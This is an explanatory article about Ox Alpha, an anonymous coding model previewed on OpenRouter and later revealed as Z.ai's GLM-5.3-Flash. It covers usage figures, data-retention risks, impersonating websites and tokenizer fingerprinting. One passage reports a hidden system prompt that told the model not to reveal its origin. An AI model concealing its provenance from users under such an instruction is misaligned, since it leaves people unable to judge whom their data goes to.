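# Ox Alpha: the anonymous coding model that Z.ai revealed as GLM-5.3-Flash

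## From anonymous listing to released weights, 20 to 26 August 2026

Ox Alpha was the code name under which Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, anonymously offered a free AI model for six days in August 2026. The model was built for programming and other long computer tasks. It appeared on 20 August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, and led the service's usage chart within days. On 26 August Z.ai told Bloomberg that the model belonged to its GLM series and promised to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, that same night. Z.ai did so under the name GLM-5.3-Flash.

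Until then, people who tried Ox Alpha knew only its short description, that it was free, and what their own tests showed. Z.ai has since published a good deal about the model, so what outsiders concluded during the anonymous week can now be checked.

### Z.ai, OpenRouter and OpenCode

Z.ai grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). It listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under its formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. By mid-July, Fortune (2026) found, its market value had at times passed 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars (about $128 billion), although its revenue the year before was only $106 million. The shares then lost 40% in two days when a rival, Moonshot, launched its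 Kimi K3 model. Z.ai's first detailed earnings report as a listed company was due on 31 August, which The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* connected with the cost of giving away a popular model. Z.ai had commercial reasons to want attention that month, as well as a developer's usual technical reasons to want testers.

GLM stands for General Language Model, according to labindex, an unofficial directory of AI laboratories. A language model takes in text and produces more text, piece by piece. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, six days before Ox Alpha appeared.

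GLM-5.3, which is easy to confuse with GLM-5.3-Flash, is a larger, text-only model. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, because GLM-5.3 was unusually capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The two weeks were to end on 28 August, so two promises of GLM weights were in the news that week. The one Z.ai made through Bloomberg on 26 August was for GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also treats the two as separate releases.

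OpenRouter, which dates from 2023, gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Without it, a developer would normally have to open an account with each company and adapt the program to each one's interface. OpenRouter users pick a model by putting its name in the request; for Ox Alpha the name was "stealth/ox-alpha". The law firm Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026) counts more than 400 available models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. On 19 August, one day before the Ox Alpha listing, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for a price that press reports put at $7 billion to more than $8 billion.

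OpenRouter sends each request to a provider, usually another company, which runs the model on its own servers and receives the prompts (the text and files that users send). The provider may be the model's developer or a hosting business that has obtained a copy. OpenRouter uses the term "stealth model" for a model whose developer stays anonymous during a preview. In its listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), OpenRouter told users that a third party had developed the model and was operating it, and that OpenRouter was neither its owner nor its provider. It also warned that the unnamed provider kept users' prompts and the model's replies.

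Ox Alpha was also available through OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools. To fix a bug, it might open the relevant files, change a few lines, run the program's tests, read the error message and try again, all without human input. OpenCode supplies the tools and the loop, and the model chooses each step. A poor choice early on can spoil everything that follows, so this work is harder for a model than answering a single question.

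### What the listing offered

OpenRouter described Ox Alpha as a reasoning model for coding, sustained agent work and production use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To fix a bug, for example, it might list the possible causes and rule them out one by one before proposing a change. Many models let the user turn reasoning off to get a faster and cheaper reply. Ox Alpha did not, so it did some reasoning even for trivial questions, which slowed its replies. This extra reasoning was free during the preview.

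The model accepted text, images and video, and replied in text. A programmer could therefore send a screenshot of a broken web page, or a recording of a button that does nothing, along with the code. The model also supported tool calling, which it needed to work as an agent. In tool calling, the model replies with a request in a fixed format, such as a command to run, and the surrounding program carries out the request and sends back the result. A related feature, structured output, let developers require answers in a format that other software can read.

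Two further figures concern size, and both count tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often part of a word. A long word such as "unbelievable" might make three tokens, and a short common word just one. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies differ between developers, so the same sentence can be 20 tokens in one model and 25 in another. Providers also measure use, and normally charge for it, by the token.

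A model's context window, which Google Cloud's *Long context* compares to short-term memory, is the most tokens it can take into account at once. Ox Alpha had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens and could write replies of up to 131,072 tokens. OpenRouter's page for the anonymous model now shows only a rounded context window of 1.0 million. The exact numbers come from *Ox Alpha*, a note that the user procrastiness wrote on the model-sharing site Hugging Face during the preview, while waiting for the weights to appear. They match the limits on OpenRouter's page for GLM-5.3-Flash, *Z.ai* (2026).

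Google's *Long context* equates 1 million tokens with 50,000 lines of code of 80 characters each, or with eight English novels of average length. The code comparison works out at four characters per token. At that rate, Ox Alpha's window holds about 4.2 million characters, which is some 52,000 lines of code or about 2,100 pages of 2,000 characters each. The longest reply comes to roughly 6,500 lines of code or 260 pages, about the length of one novel.

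These figures are rough because Google made its comparison for its own Gemini models, whose tokenizer differs from Z.ai's, and because most real lines of code are shorter than 80 characters, so more of them would fit. The window also has to hold the model's output, so a request that left room for the longest possible reply could contain at most 917,504 tokens of input. The reply limit covers the reasoning as well as the visible answer, so a hard problem that leads to long reasoning leaves less room for the code the user asked for.

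For an agent, the large window matters more than the comparison with novels suggests. The agent adds every file it opens and every error message it receives to a record of the task, and it usually sends the whole record to the model again at each step. A session that begins with a one-line request can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens within hours. With a small window, the agent has to drop or summarise earlier material and may lose the record of why it made a change. A million-token window delays this and can hold all of a small or medium-sized project. In a project of several hundred thousand lines, the agent still has to choose which files to read. The window's size also doesn't show how reliably the model will find one important line among 50,000.

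The model was free for both input and output for a limited time, with an end date that depended on the platform. OpenRouter emailed users that free access there would run through 24 August, according to OODA Loop's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, while OpenCode promised a full week.

### The week in order

- Thursday 20 August: OpenRouter put up the listing, and OpenCode offered the model on the same day. OpenCode announced nearly unlimited use and said that the provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. The offer narrowed the field of suspects, since few companies could afford to give away computing on that scale.

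- Friday 21 August: the guessing was well under way. 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal also known as Ifeng, named two favourites. One was the electronics company Xiaomi, which had earlier tested a model on OpenRouter under the name Hunter Alpha. The other, and the more popular guess, was Z.ai, because a user had found that Ox Alpha cut up text exactly as the GLM models do.

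- Saturday 22 August: opinion had become less settled. Z.ai was still the leading theory, wrote Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, but a competing analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. The AI analyst Andrew Curran observed that people seemed less sure of anything than they had been the night before. Others considered the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, another DeepLearning.AI item, found that its tokenizer did not fit.

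- Monday 24 August: CTGT, a research firm, published a set of tests that matched Ox Alpha to the GLM-5 series.

- Wednesday 26 August: Z.ai confirmed to Bloomberg that it had made the model, and published the weights that night.

Many people suspected Z.ai from the start, partly because it had released a model anonymously before. In February a model called Pony Alpha had appeared on OpenRouter, on the 8th according to CGTN and on the 6th according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, and on the 11th Z.ai revealed it as GLM-5. The name Ox Alpha followed the same pattern of an animal and then "Alpha". Z.ai said it had taken the name from *Niu Lai*, or "Ox Comes", a film that had recently been released in China. Chinese readers caught the reference at once, and the Ifeng report joked about it in its headline five days before Z.ai explained the name.

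Z.ai said it tested the model anonymously to gather feedback from users. The Next Web pointed out that a company that withholds its name can also see how a model does before deciding what to claim for it. The mystery also brought Z.ai a week of free publicity.

OpenRouter's listing gives 20 August as Ox Alpha's release date, but some accounts put it later. Bloomberg dated the model's appearance to the weekend, which would mean 22 or 23 August, but the Ifeng report had already come out on Friday evening. The later date may have arisen because Ox Alpha reached the top of OpenRouter's chart over the weekend, when many people outside the industry first heard of it.

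### The confirmation and the release

Z.ai confirmed to Luz Ding of Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was a new version of its GLM series and said the weights would follow the same night. The Next Web and OODA Loop relayed the story before the release. CTGT and the users who had compared tokenizers had inferred the maker from traits of the model, but another company could still have built it on an older GLM model, whose weights were free to download. Z.ai had now claimed the model as its own and promised a release that anyone could check within a day.

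The release followed within hours. Z.ai's post on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, said the company had previewed the model as Ox Alpha and linked to the weights on Hugging Face, offered under the permissive MIT License. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported the weights as available there on 26 August. In China, Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) appeared on the 27th and placed the announcement late on the previous day. Z.ai therefore promised and released the weights on 26 August, though many readers learned of this a day later.

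Z.ai put the model's weights, about 320 billion numbers, on Hugging Face. During training, a model learns from examples by adjusting these numbers to improve its output. Once fixed, they determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. Developers call weights open when anyone may download and run them under a stated licence. The term does not cover the training data, in this case 30 trillion tokens, which a company can keep private.

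Between 25 and 27 August, users stopped having to depend on a single anonymous operator. During the preview, the model ran only on that operator's servers, and the operator could have changed or withdrawn it at any moment. OpenRouter has since added a line to the old listing that identifies Z.ai as the model's developer and operator, so the prompts from the anonymous week went to Z.ai. OpenRouter's page for GLM-5.3-Flash lists 36 providers, including American and European hosting companies, and users with suitable hardware can run the released model themselves.

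## What the model's popularity did and did not show

Ox Alpha led OpenRouter's usage chart in the seven days to 25 August, although it had been available for only six of them. Yicai Global reported that it processed about 23.2 trillion tokens there that week, twice the 11.6 trillion of its nearest rival, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. The internet security company Netcraft reported in a blog post, *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026), that the model processed more than 5 trillion tokens on its busiest day.

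Use was still growing when the preview ended. DoNews' weekly report on OpenRouter's figures, *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026), recorded 11.6 trillion tokens for the model by Sunday 23 August, so Monday and Tuesday must have added about as many as the first four days. In *中国AI大模型调用量连续十八周领跑*, 宋 (2026) reported another 15.7 trillion for the week that began on 24 August, which brings the preview's total to about 27 trillion.

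Those are large numbers for OpenRouter. Its total for all models rose by 18.1 trillion tokens in the week to 23 August, and Ox Alpha's traffic equalled nearly two-thirds of that rise. It is much harder to tell from these numbers how many people used the model, whether it did what they asked, or whether they would have paid for it.

### How one session uses millions of tokens

OpenRouter ranks models by the total number of tokens they read and write. It warns in its *LLM Rankings* that the chart measures adoption, not quality, and that token totals do not count users, requests or money spent. Models also write different amounts for the same task. Ox Alpha's reasoning could not be turned off, so it added tokens even to simple replies.

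Agents raise the count far more because they usually resend the whole record of the task at each step. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step then adds 2,000 tokens, about 500 written by the model and the rest from opened files and error messages. The model reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second and 218,000 at the hundredth.

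With a starting record of C tokens, d new tokens per step and n steps, the model reads this many tokens in total:

nC + d × n(n − 1)/2

For 100 steps, that is 100 × 20,000 + 2,000 × 4,950, or 11.9 million tokens. Almost all of these are reread tokens, since the model writes only 50,000 and the finished record is 220,000 tokens long. The second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 200-step session uses nearly 44 million tokens, almost four times as many.

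Providers can make the rereading cheap by storing the results for text the model has already processed, but this text still counts towards the ranking. It made up about 90% of the traffic of another DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, according to OpenRouter figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

Ox Alpha's 23.2 trillion tokens would amount to about 1.9 million sessions of 12 million tokens each, or 320,000 sessions a day. One programmer can run several agents at once, so the number of people could be much smaller. If the model had been used only for short chats of 1,000 tokens, the same total would amount to 23 billion exchanges.

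OpenCode's approximate user numbers allow a better guess. On 10 September, when GLM-5.3-Flash already had a price, about 21,000 people used it through OpenCode, for a total of 603 billion tokens, according to OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026). That is about 29 million tokens per person in one day. If people on OpenRouter had used Ox Alpha as heavily, a 5-trillion-token day would have taken roughly 175,000 of them. This guess could be much too high or much too low, because some of OpenRouter's traffic comes from apps that each serve many users, and people may be more wasteful with a free model.

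A failed attempt can also add more to the token count than a successful one. In the example above, an agent that fixes the bug in 20 steps uses about 0.8 million tokens, while one that gives up after 100 steps without fixing it uses 15 times as many. A heavily used model also need not be among the most capable. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* noted that in the week to 1 November the most used model on OpenRouter, a newer version of V4.1 Flash, scored only 32 on a broad index of model ability, well behind the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 series.

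### What free access hides

People who pay for a model at least show that they think its results are worth the money. Ox Alpha's popularity did not show this, because OpenCode offered nearly unlimited free use for a week. Users could give the model tasks they would never have paid for, run the same task several times, or leave agents working overnight.

Token use is a poor measure of spending, even among paid models. Paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, while spending grew only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimated in April that Anthropic, whose models are expensive, had 12.3% of the tokens but 46.3% of the spending among the leading developers. Ox Alpha's share of spending in its record week was zero. Zhong Xinlong,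 a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, said in China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) that heavy use does not necessarily mean technological leadership or commercial success.

OpenCode advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, but this was the provider's own figure and outsiders could not check it. That daily capacity was more than all the models on OpenRouter together processed in the whole week to 23 August. Z.ai later put the week's use at tens of trillions of tokens across both platforms, less than a seventh of the 700 trillion the stated capacity would have allowed, so the preview never tested the claim. The advertised figure did suggest to programmers that they could start long jobs without running into a limit.

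### Use after the model had a price

The free listing closed on 26 August, and Z.ai began charging a discounted introductory price for GLM-5.3-Flash. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨智谱、DeepSeek、腾讯“近身肉搏”，韩国首现上榜选手* reported that the model processed 12.4 trillion tokens in the first full week after that. This was just over half of Ox Alpha's total for the seven days to 25 August.

It then roughly held that level. It ranked second in early October, though DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed more than three times as much (Chu, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, 2026). By late November it was third (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). The shares in the last column below are calculated from the reported totals.

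| Week ending | Model | Tokens (trillions) | Rank | All models (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Ox Alpha, from the 20th | 11.6 | joint 1st | 93.4 | 12% |
| 30 August | Ox Alpha, to the 26th | 15.7 | 1st | 113 | 14% |
| 30 August | GLM-5.3-Flash, from the 26th | 6.16 | 6th | 113 | 5% |
| 6 September | GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.4 | 3rd | 115 | 11% |
| 13 September | GLM-5.3-Flash | 11.9 | 3rd | 127 | 9% |
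| 27 September | GLM-5.3-Flash | 16.3 | 2nd | – | – |
| 11 October | GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.2 | 2nd | 172 | 7% |
| 22 November | GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.2 | 3rd | 210 | 6% |

The model's traffic held steady, but its share of OpenRouter's total fell because total traffic grew by more than 80% between early September and late November. Some of the model's use had also moved to places OpenRouter's chart doesn't count, because companies could now run the released weights themselves or buy access directly from a host.

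Daily figures are a worse guide to the model's popularity than weekly ones. On 22 September the model led OpenRouter's daily chart with 4.36 trillion tokens, up 73%, according to 财经网's *GLM-5.3-Flash调用量暴增73%，智谱登顶OpenRouter* (2026). The average for that week was 2.3 trillion a day, about half as much. The chart image in the 财经网 report is stored in Z.ai's account on Feishu, an online office service, so the company probably supplied it.

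Daily use of GLM-5.3-Flash fluctuated more on OpenCode. It fell from 603 billion tokens on 10 September to 245 billion on 3 October, then jumped to 1.4 trillion on 17 October. That day, use of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor dropped from 5.3 trillion to 1.2 trillion, so some programmers had probably switched from Muse Spark to GLM-5.3-Flash. By early November, about 62% of the people who used GLM-5.3-Flash in one week used it again the next, compared with 73% for V4.1 Flash.

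Use of Space Bunny Alpha, another anonymous model from the same autumn, fell similarly. The Chinese developer MiniMax had tested its M3.1 Flash under that name. DoNews found that the model processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.23 trillion in its first paid one, a drop of about 55%. But usage can fall for reasons other than price. 张 (2026) reported in *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四，DeepSeek一个模* that Space Bunny Alpha drew nearly 14 trillion tokens in the days after its launch on 23 September, but only 4.2 trillion in the week to 11 October, when nobody had yet claimed it. Part of Ox Alpha's traffic probably came from curiosity too, and would have faded even if the model had stayed free. DoNews thought it hard to tell how much of the later demand for GLM-5.3-Flash came from the preview.

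### Why developers test anonymously, and what users bear

Releasing a model anonymously lets a developer learn what people think of it without the influence of the company's name, which can hurt a little-known company or help a famous one. This worked only partly for Ox Alpha, because many users suspected Z.ai by the second day and everyone knew the model was free. Patrick Collison, who called the model "very impressive", also had a business interest, since his company, Stripe, was buying OpenRouter.

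A public preview also brings in real work from programmers, including unfinished projects, vague requests and enormous files that a company's own testers would struggle to invent, all arriving at once. The simultaneous load mattered to Z.ai because it was running a cluster of Chinese-made chips under heavy public traffic for the first time. Speculation about who had made the model then brought publicity.

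American companies had tested models anonymously before. In spring 2024 OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o under names such as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two unnamed models. In April 2025 it previewed GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha.

Chinese developers followed with a string of previews in 2026:

- February: Z.ai tested GLM-5 as Pony Alpha.
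- March: Xiaomi tested MiMo-V2-Pro as Hunter Alpha.
- April: Ant Group, a financial technology company, tested Ling-2.6-flash as Elephant Alpha.
- Late April: Meituan, a delivery company, launched LongCat-2.0 as Owl Alpha, and acknowledged it at the end of June.

A successful preview does not guarantee a popular product. LongCat-2.0 dropped out of OpenRouter's weekly top 20 after Meituan named it and had not returned by November, although OpenRouter is not Meituan's main outlet.

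Users got the model for free but took on risks that a named supplier would normally share. The provider kept their prompts, and they had no company to hold accountable if something went wrong. When Z.ai claimed the model, the anonymous listing abruptly stopped working, and so did the websites that depended on it.

Many of those websites were a risk to their visitors. Netcraft counted 80 new web addresses containing "oxalpha" or "ox-alpha" between 20 and 26 August. Some offered a chat page that passed questions on to the free model, so their owners could read everything a visitor typed. One site invited visitors to paste in an entire codebase. On 26 August, before Z.ai claimed the model, Google's first result for the model's name was one of these chat pages. Z.ai could not ask for the sites' removal without revealing that the model was its own, and visitors had no official site to compare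 them with. Netcraft sells protection against impersonation, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It did not report that any of the sites had stolen code.

### When private tests distort a ranking

Anonymous testing can also mislead people who never use the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which turns visitors' votes into a public ranking. It found that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

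Every score contains some luck. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points too high. A company that tests one version and publishes the result gets no such advantage.

The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that any developer could submit several versions, so a company that chose to submit fewer was not being treated unfairly. They also objected to simulations that treat all the versions as equally good, because real versions differ and a company that picks the highest scorer is partly picking its best model. That is a fair point, but it reduces the bonus without removing it. The size of the remaining bonus depends on how much the versions differ in quality and how many votes each one receives.

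Ox Alpha was a single public listing, and OpenRouter's usage chart showed its traffic while the preview was still running. But developers can choose which previews to claim. If an anonymous model attracts little interest, its maker can withdraw it without revealing who made it, so the list of known precedents probably contains a higher share of successes than a full list would.

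## Deciding what to send to an unnamed provider

On 20 August a developer could connect Ox Alpha to a coding tool within minutes and use it for free. Deciding which files to let it read was harder, because OpenRouter had warned that an unknown company would keep whatever it received.

### From the coding tool to the provider

Suppose the developer asks an agent to find out why customers can't log in. The agent opens the login code, then a settings file that contains the database password. It runs the program and gets an error message with a customer's email address in it. The developer has typed one sentence, but the agent has sent the code, the password and the address to the model, and it sends them again at every later step.

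Early in the preview, OpenRouter listed three such tools, omp, Hermes Agent and Claude Code, as the apps with the most Ox Alpha traffic, at 1.5 to 1.8 billion tokens each. It described Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as one that "reads your entire codebase". Developers who use a tool like this control what leaves their computer mainly by limiting which folders the tool can open.

OpenRouter receives the request next and can read all of it. It says in its documentation that it doesn't store prompts or replies unless the user opts in, with some exceptions. It screens requests for child sexual abuse material and may keep what it flags. On certain routes, it or the provider may also keep prompts to prevent abuse. OpenRouter sorts a small sample of prompts by topic for its rankings, without linking the results to an account. It also records details of every request, such as token counts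 and response times, and doesn't delete activity logs when a user asks.

The request then goes to the provider. Ox Alpha had only one, which OpenRouter listed as "Stealth". The company had to read the prompts to answer them, and it kept the prompts and replies.

OpenCode, by contrast, advertised zero retention for the same model, SiliconANGLE reported, and it also did not name the provider. Z.ai may have handled the two routes differently, or one of the statements may have been wrong, but users had no way to check either statement.

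### What the terms permitted

In the listing, OpenRouter clearly promised only that the provider would not use prompts and replies for training. This made a later model less likely to reproduce a user's code, but it did not prevent the provider's employees from reading stored prompts or a thief from copying them. For all other uses of this data, OpenRouter referred users to its Stealth Model Terms.

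OpenRouter had already added a separate agreement for anonymous models to its general terms in July, according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The current version, OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), is dated 14 September, nearly three weeks after the preview ended, so its wording may differ from what users accepted in August.

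Under the September version, users give OpenRouter a perpetual and irrevocable licence to copy, store and distribute their content to run and improve its service. OpenRouter may also license the content to the anonymous provider for training, evaluating and improving the model, but only if the model's listing discloses training. During the preview, SiliconANGLE noticed that the general terms for anonymous models covered training, while Ox Alpha's listing ruled it out. If the August terms contained the same condition, they were consistent with the listing, and Z.ai had no permission to train on the prompts.

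It is much less clear what Z.ai could do with the prompts instead, because the agreement doesn't list permitted uses for a provider that keeps prompts without training on them. For example, Z.ai staff could have read failed sessions to find out where the model went wrong. That would not be surprising, since Z.ai said it ran the preview to gather feedback. The agreement also sets no limit on how long a provider may keep prompts and gives users no right to have them deleted.

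One clause describes free access as given in return for users' content, which includes their prompts. OpenRouter gives users some protection by replacing each user's ID with a hashed identifier, a string that doesn't reveal the original, and by forbidding providers to work out who the users are. But code often identifies its owner anyway, through copyright notices, email addresses or the names of internal servers.

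The agreement also makes users responsible for having the right to share whatever they submit. They may not submit health, financial or other sensitive information, or use the model on behalf of a third party. A freelancer who used Ox Alpha on a client's code could have broken several of these rules in one session, and would have had to explain any leak to the client.

### How far users can trust a promise about data

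In November, three months after the preview, research by the security company Dragos showed that providers do not always keep such promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) described how the company sent AI services about two million prompts containing canary tokens, traps that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If a person or system visited the address or tried the keys, the researchers knew which prompt that person or system had read.

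The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers had leaked customers' data and didn't know until the researchers told them. In one case, someone was trying the stolen keys within hours. In the other two, the stolen requests included some that the researchers had marked for zero data retention, a setting meant to stop the provider from routinely storing them. Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models.

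OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's connection for one model), some only as a precaution. The researchers had found no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter links to notices from three affected providers, Novita, Phala and Together, and says that others have not published one. Z.ai is not among these three.

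These findings weaken the case against anonymous models a little, because named companies evidently don't always protect their customers' data. But a name is very useful after a leak. Atlas Cloud, which resells models from the Chinese developer MiniMax, told users of three of those models to treat any password or key they had sent as exposed. If Ox Alpha's provider had suffered a breach in August, users could have read about it in the news without realising that the company was their provider.

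According to anoni.net, developers using OpenRouter can set a request to exclude all providers that may store data. This should have blocked Ox Alpha altogether, since its only provider stored data. A user who had only switched off training would still have reached the model, because that setting allows providers that keep prompts but don't train on them.

### Recourse before and after the reveal

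During the preview, OpenRouter was the only company users could ask about their data, and their rights against it were narrow. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* require users to take disputes other than small claims to an arbitrator instead of a court, and bar them from joining a class action. The terms also cap OpenRouter's liability at 12 months' fees or $100, according to ConductAtlas. Someone who had used only free models could therefore recover $100 at most. ConductAtlas also notes that OpenRouter's privacy policy disclaims responsibility for what model providers do with users' text.

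When OpenRouter added Z.ai's name to the old listing, it repeated the promise about training but did not mention deleting the prompts users had already sent. Users can now ask Z.ai to delete them, but Z.ai may have trouble finding them. The hashed identifiers that protect users' privacy also prevent Z.ai from looking up prompts by name or email address, so a user might have to quote a distinctive line of code.

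The discovery that Z.ai was the provider was bad news for some American companies. SiliconANGLE reported that the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, on its Entity List in January 2025 on the grounds that the listed companies were helping to modernise China's military. The list restricts exports to these companies, and exports can include technical data as well as goods. A company that pasted controlled data into Ox Alpha could have sent it to a listed company without knowing. Public code is much less likely to cause this problem.

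Chinese law offers foreign users little obvious protection. Article 11 of China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbids providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user or unlawfully sharing users' records with others. But anoni.net notes that the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and people abroad reached Ox Alpha through an American company. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, which is one reason some foreign companies avoid Chinese providers. There is no public sign that the authorities asked for prompts from the preview.

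European companies also had to consider EU law, which restricts transfers of personal data outside the bloc. A company can't assess a transfer properly without knowing who will receive the data and where. OpenRouter offers large customers EU in-region routing, which keeps all processing inside the EU, but marks Ox Alpha as unavailable through it.

### Websites that borrowed the name

Some people unknowingly sent their messages through another unknown party by using one of the unofficial chat pages that Netcraft found. These pages, called wrappers, only pass questions and replies between the visitor and someone else's model. Some copied OpenRouter's description of Ox Alpha, which made them look official.

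A wrapper's owner holds the OpenRouter account, so a visitor's own OpenRouter privacy settings have no effect. OpenRouter's September agreement forbids users from giving third parties access to anonymous models, but this does little to protect a visitor whose code the owner has already copied.

Netcraft concluded that the owners of these sites had probably been relaying traffic and did not run the model themselves. The sites had suffered the same slowdowns as people using the free model directly, and they failed when the free listing closed. One that the researchers tested returned a "not found" error. At least one of the chat pages later worked again.

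A Hugging Face page also used the name Ox Alpha for a model with about 800 billion weights and all rights reserved, whereas GLM-5.3-Flash has about 320 billion and a permissive licence. The page gave the model's total size as 100 gigabytes, but 800 billion weights at the stated 1.58 bits each would take up about 158. Users who wanted the real Ox Alpha were safest using OpenRouter's own listing or OpenCode.

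### What to send and what to keep back

There were good reasons to try Ox Alpha despite all this. It was free and capable, and much useful programming involves nothing confidential. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project could have used it to work through a backlog of bug reports, with almost no risk if the provider kept a copy. A company could have found out early whether the model suited its work, and been ready when a named version arrived. Netcraft similarly recommended testing anonymous models under controlled conditions but keeping real codebases in trusted environments.

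The main question is how much harm would follow if the material became public, since a user cannot rule that out. This leads to a different answer for each kind of material:

- Public code is fine to send, because anyone can already read it. The developer should first check that the local copy doesn't contain unpublished work, such as the fix for a security flaw that the project hasn't announced yet.

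- Synthetic tasks, which the developer invents for the purpose, are also fine. They can be quite realistic. A developer who wants help with a bug in private code can often reproduce it in a short program with made-up names and data. Private test questions for comparing models are an exception, because a provider that keeps them could later train on them, and its next model's score would then mean little.

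- Private code should stay back unless its owner has agreed to the risk. A programmer may reasonably decide to share a hobby project. An employee or contractor shouldn't make that decision for a company, which can use a named provider under contract or, now that the weights are public, run the model itself.

- Secrets should never go to an unnamed provider. These include passwords, access keys, customer records and other personal data. Even for named services the official advice can be strict: anoni.net cites a July 2026 guide in which Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office tells government staff not to enter classified or personal data into external AI platforms. Anyone who sent Ox Alpha a working password or key should replace it.

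An agent can easily break these rules by itself, because it opens files the developer didn't mention. It also runs commands the model requests, so an unnamed provider can affect the developer's computer as well as read from it. The safest way to test such a model is on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds only the files the developer is willing to share and no working passwords. The developer can add a canary token of their own to those files, and may then find out if someone reads the prompts and tries to use the token.

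## Working out who made it

Identifying Ox Alpha meant finding out which family of models its vocabulary came from, who ran the servers, and exactly which model it was. People easily confused these questions during the anonymous week, but answering one doesn't settle the others. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers Z.ai's GLM-5.1 through its own interface, so a GLM model isn't necessarily running at Z.ai. A model built on GLM may also be another company's product. For example, the American company Writer has named GLM-5.2 as the base of its Palmyra X6 (Parikh, *Forty Questions*, 2026).

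Testers could not identify Ox Alpha's maker by asking it. The Next Web reported that CTGT had found a system prompt, text that an operator puts ahead of the user's messages, instructing the model not to reveal anything about its origin. Even a direct answer would have been weak evidence, because models learn from text that includes other models' output and sometimes name the wrong company. Testers instead looked for fingerprints, measurable traits of a model or its servers that are hard to hide. Z.ai's confirmation on 26 August showed that most of them had identified the right company.

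### Counting tokens from outside

Developers normally set a model's vocabulary before training. A program starts from single bytes or characters in a large body of text and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, so common words usually stay whole. Vocabularies can differ even between models from the same developer. In an example from the University of New Mexico, a French request for a train ticket to Tokyo takes 19 tokens in GPT-4 and 15 in GPT-5. But developers seldom replace a vocabulary, because a model's weights only work with the one it was trained on.

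Outsiders can't see how a hidden model splits their text, but the service usually reports how many tokens each prompt contained. That number also covers labels and any system prompt the operator has added. The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), about Z.ai's previous anonymous model, explains how to get around this. The tester sends a short base prompt such as "Hello", then sends it again with a probe string added, and subtracts:

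tokens in the probe = count for base prompt and probe − count for base prompt

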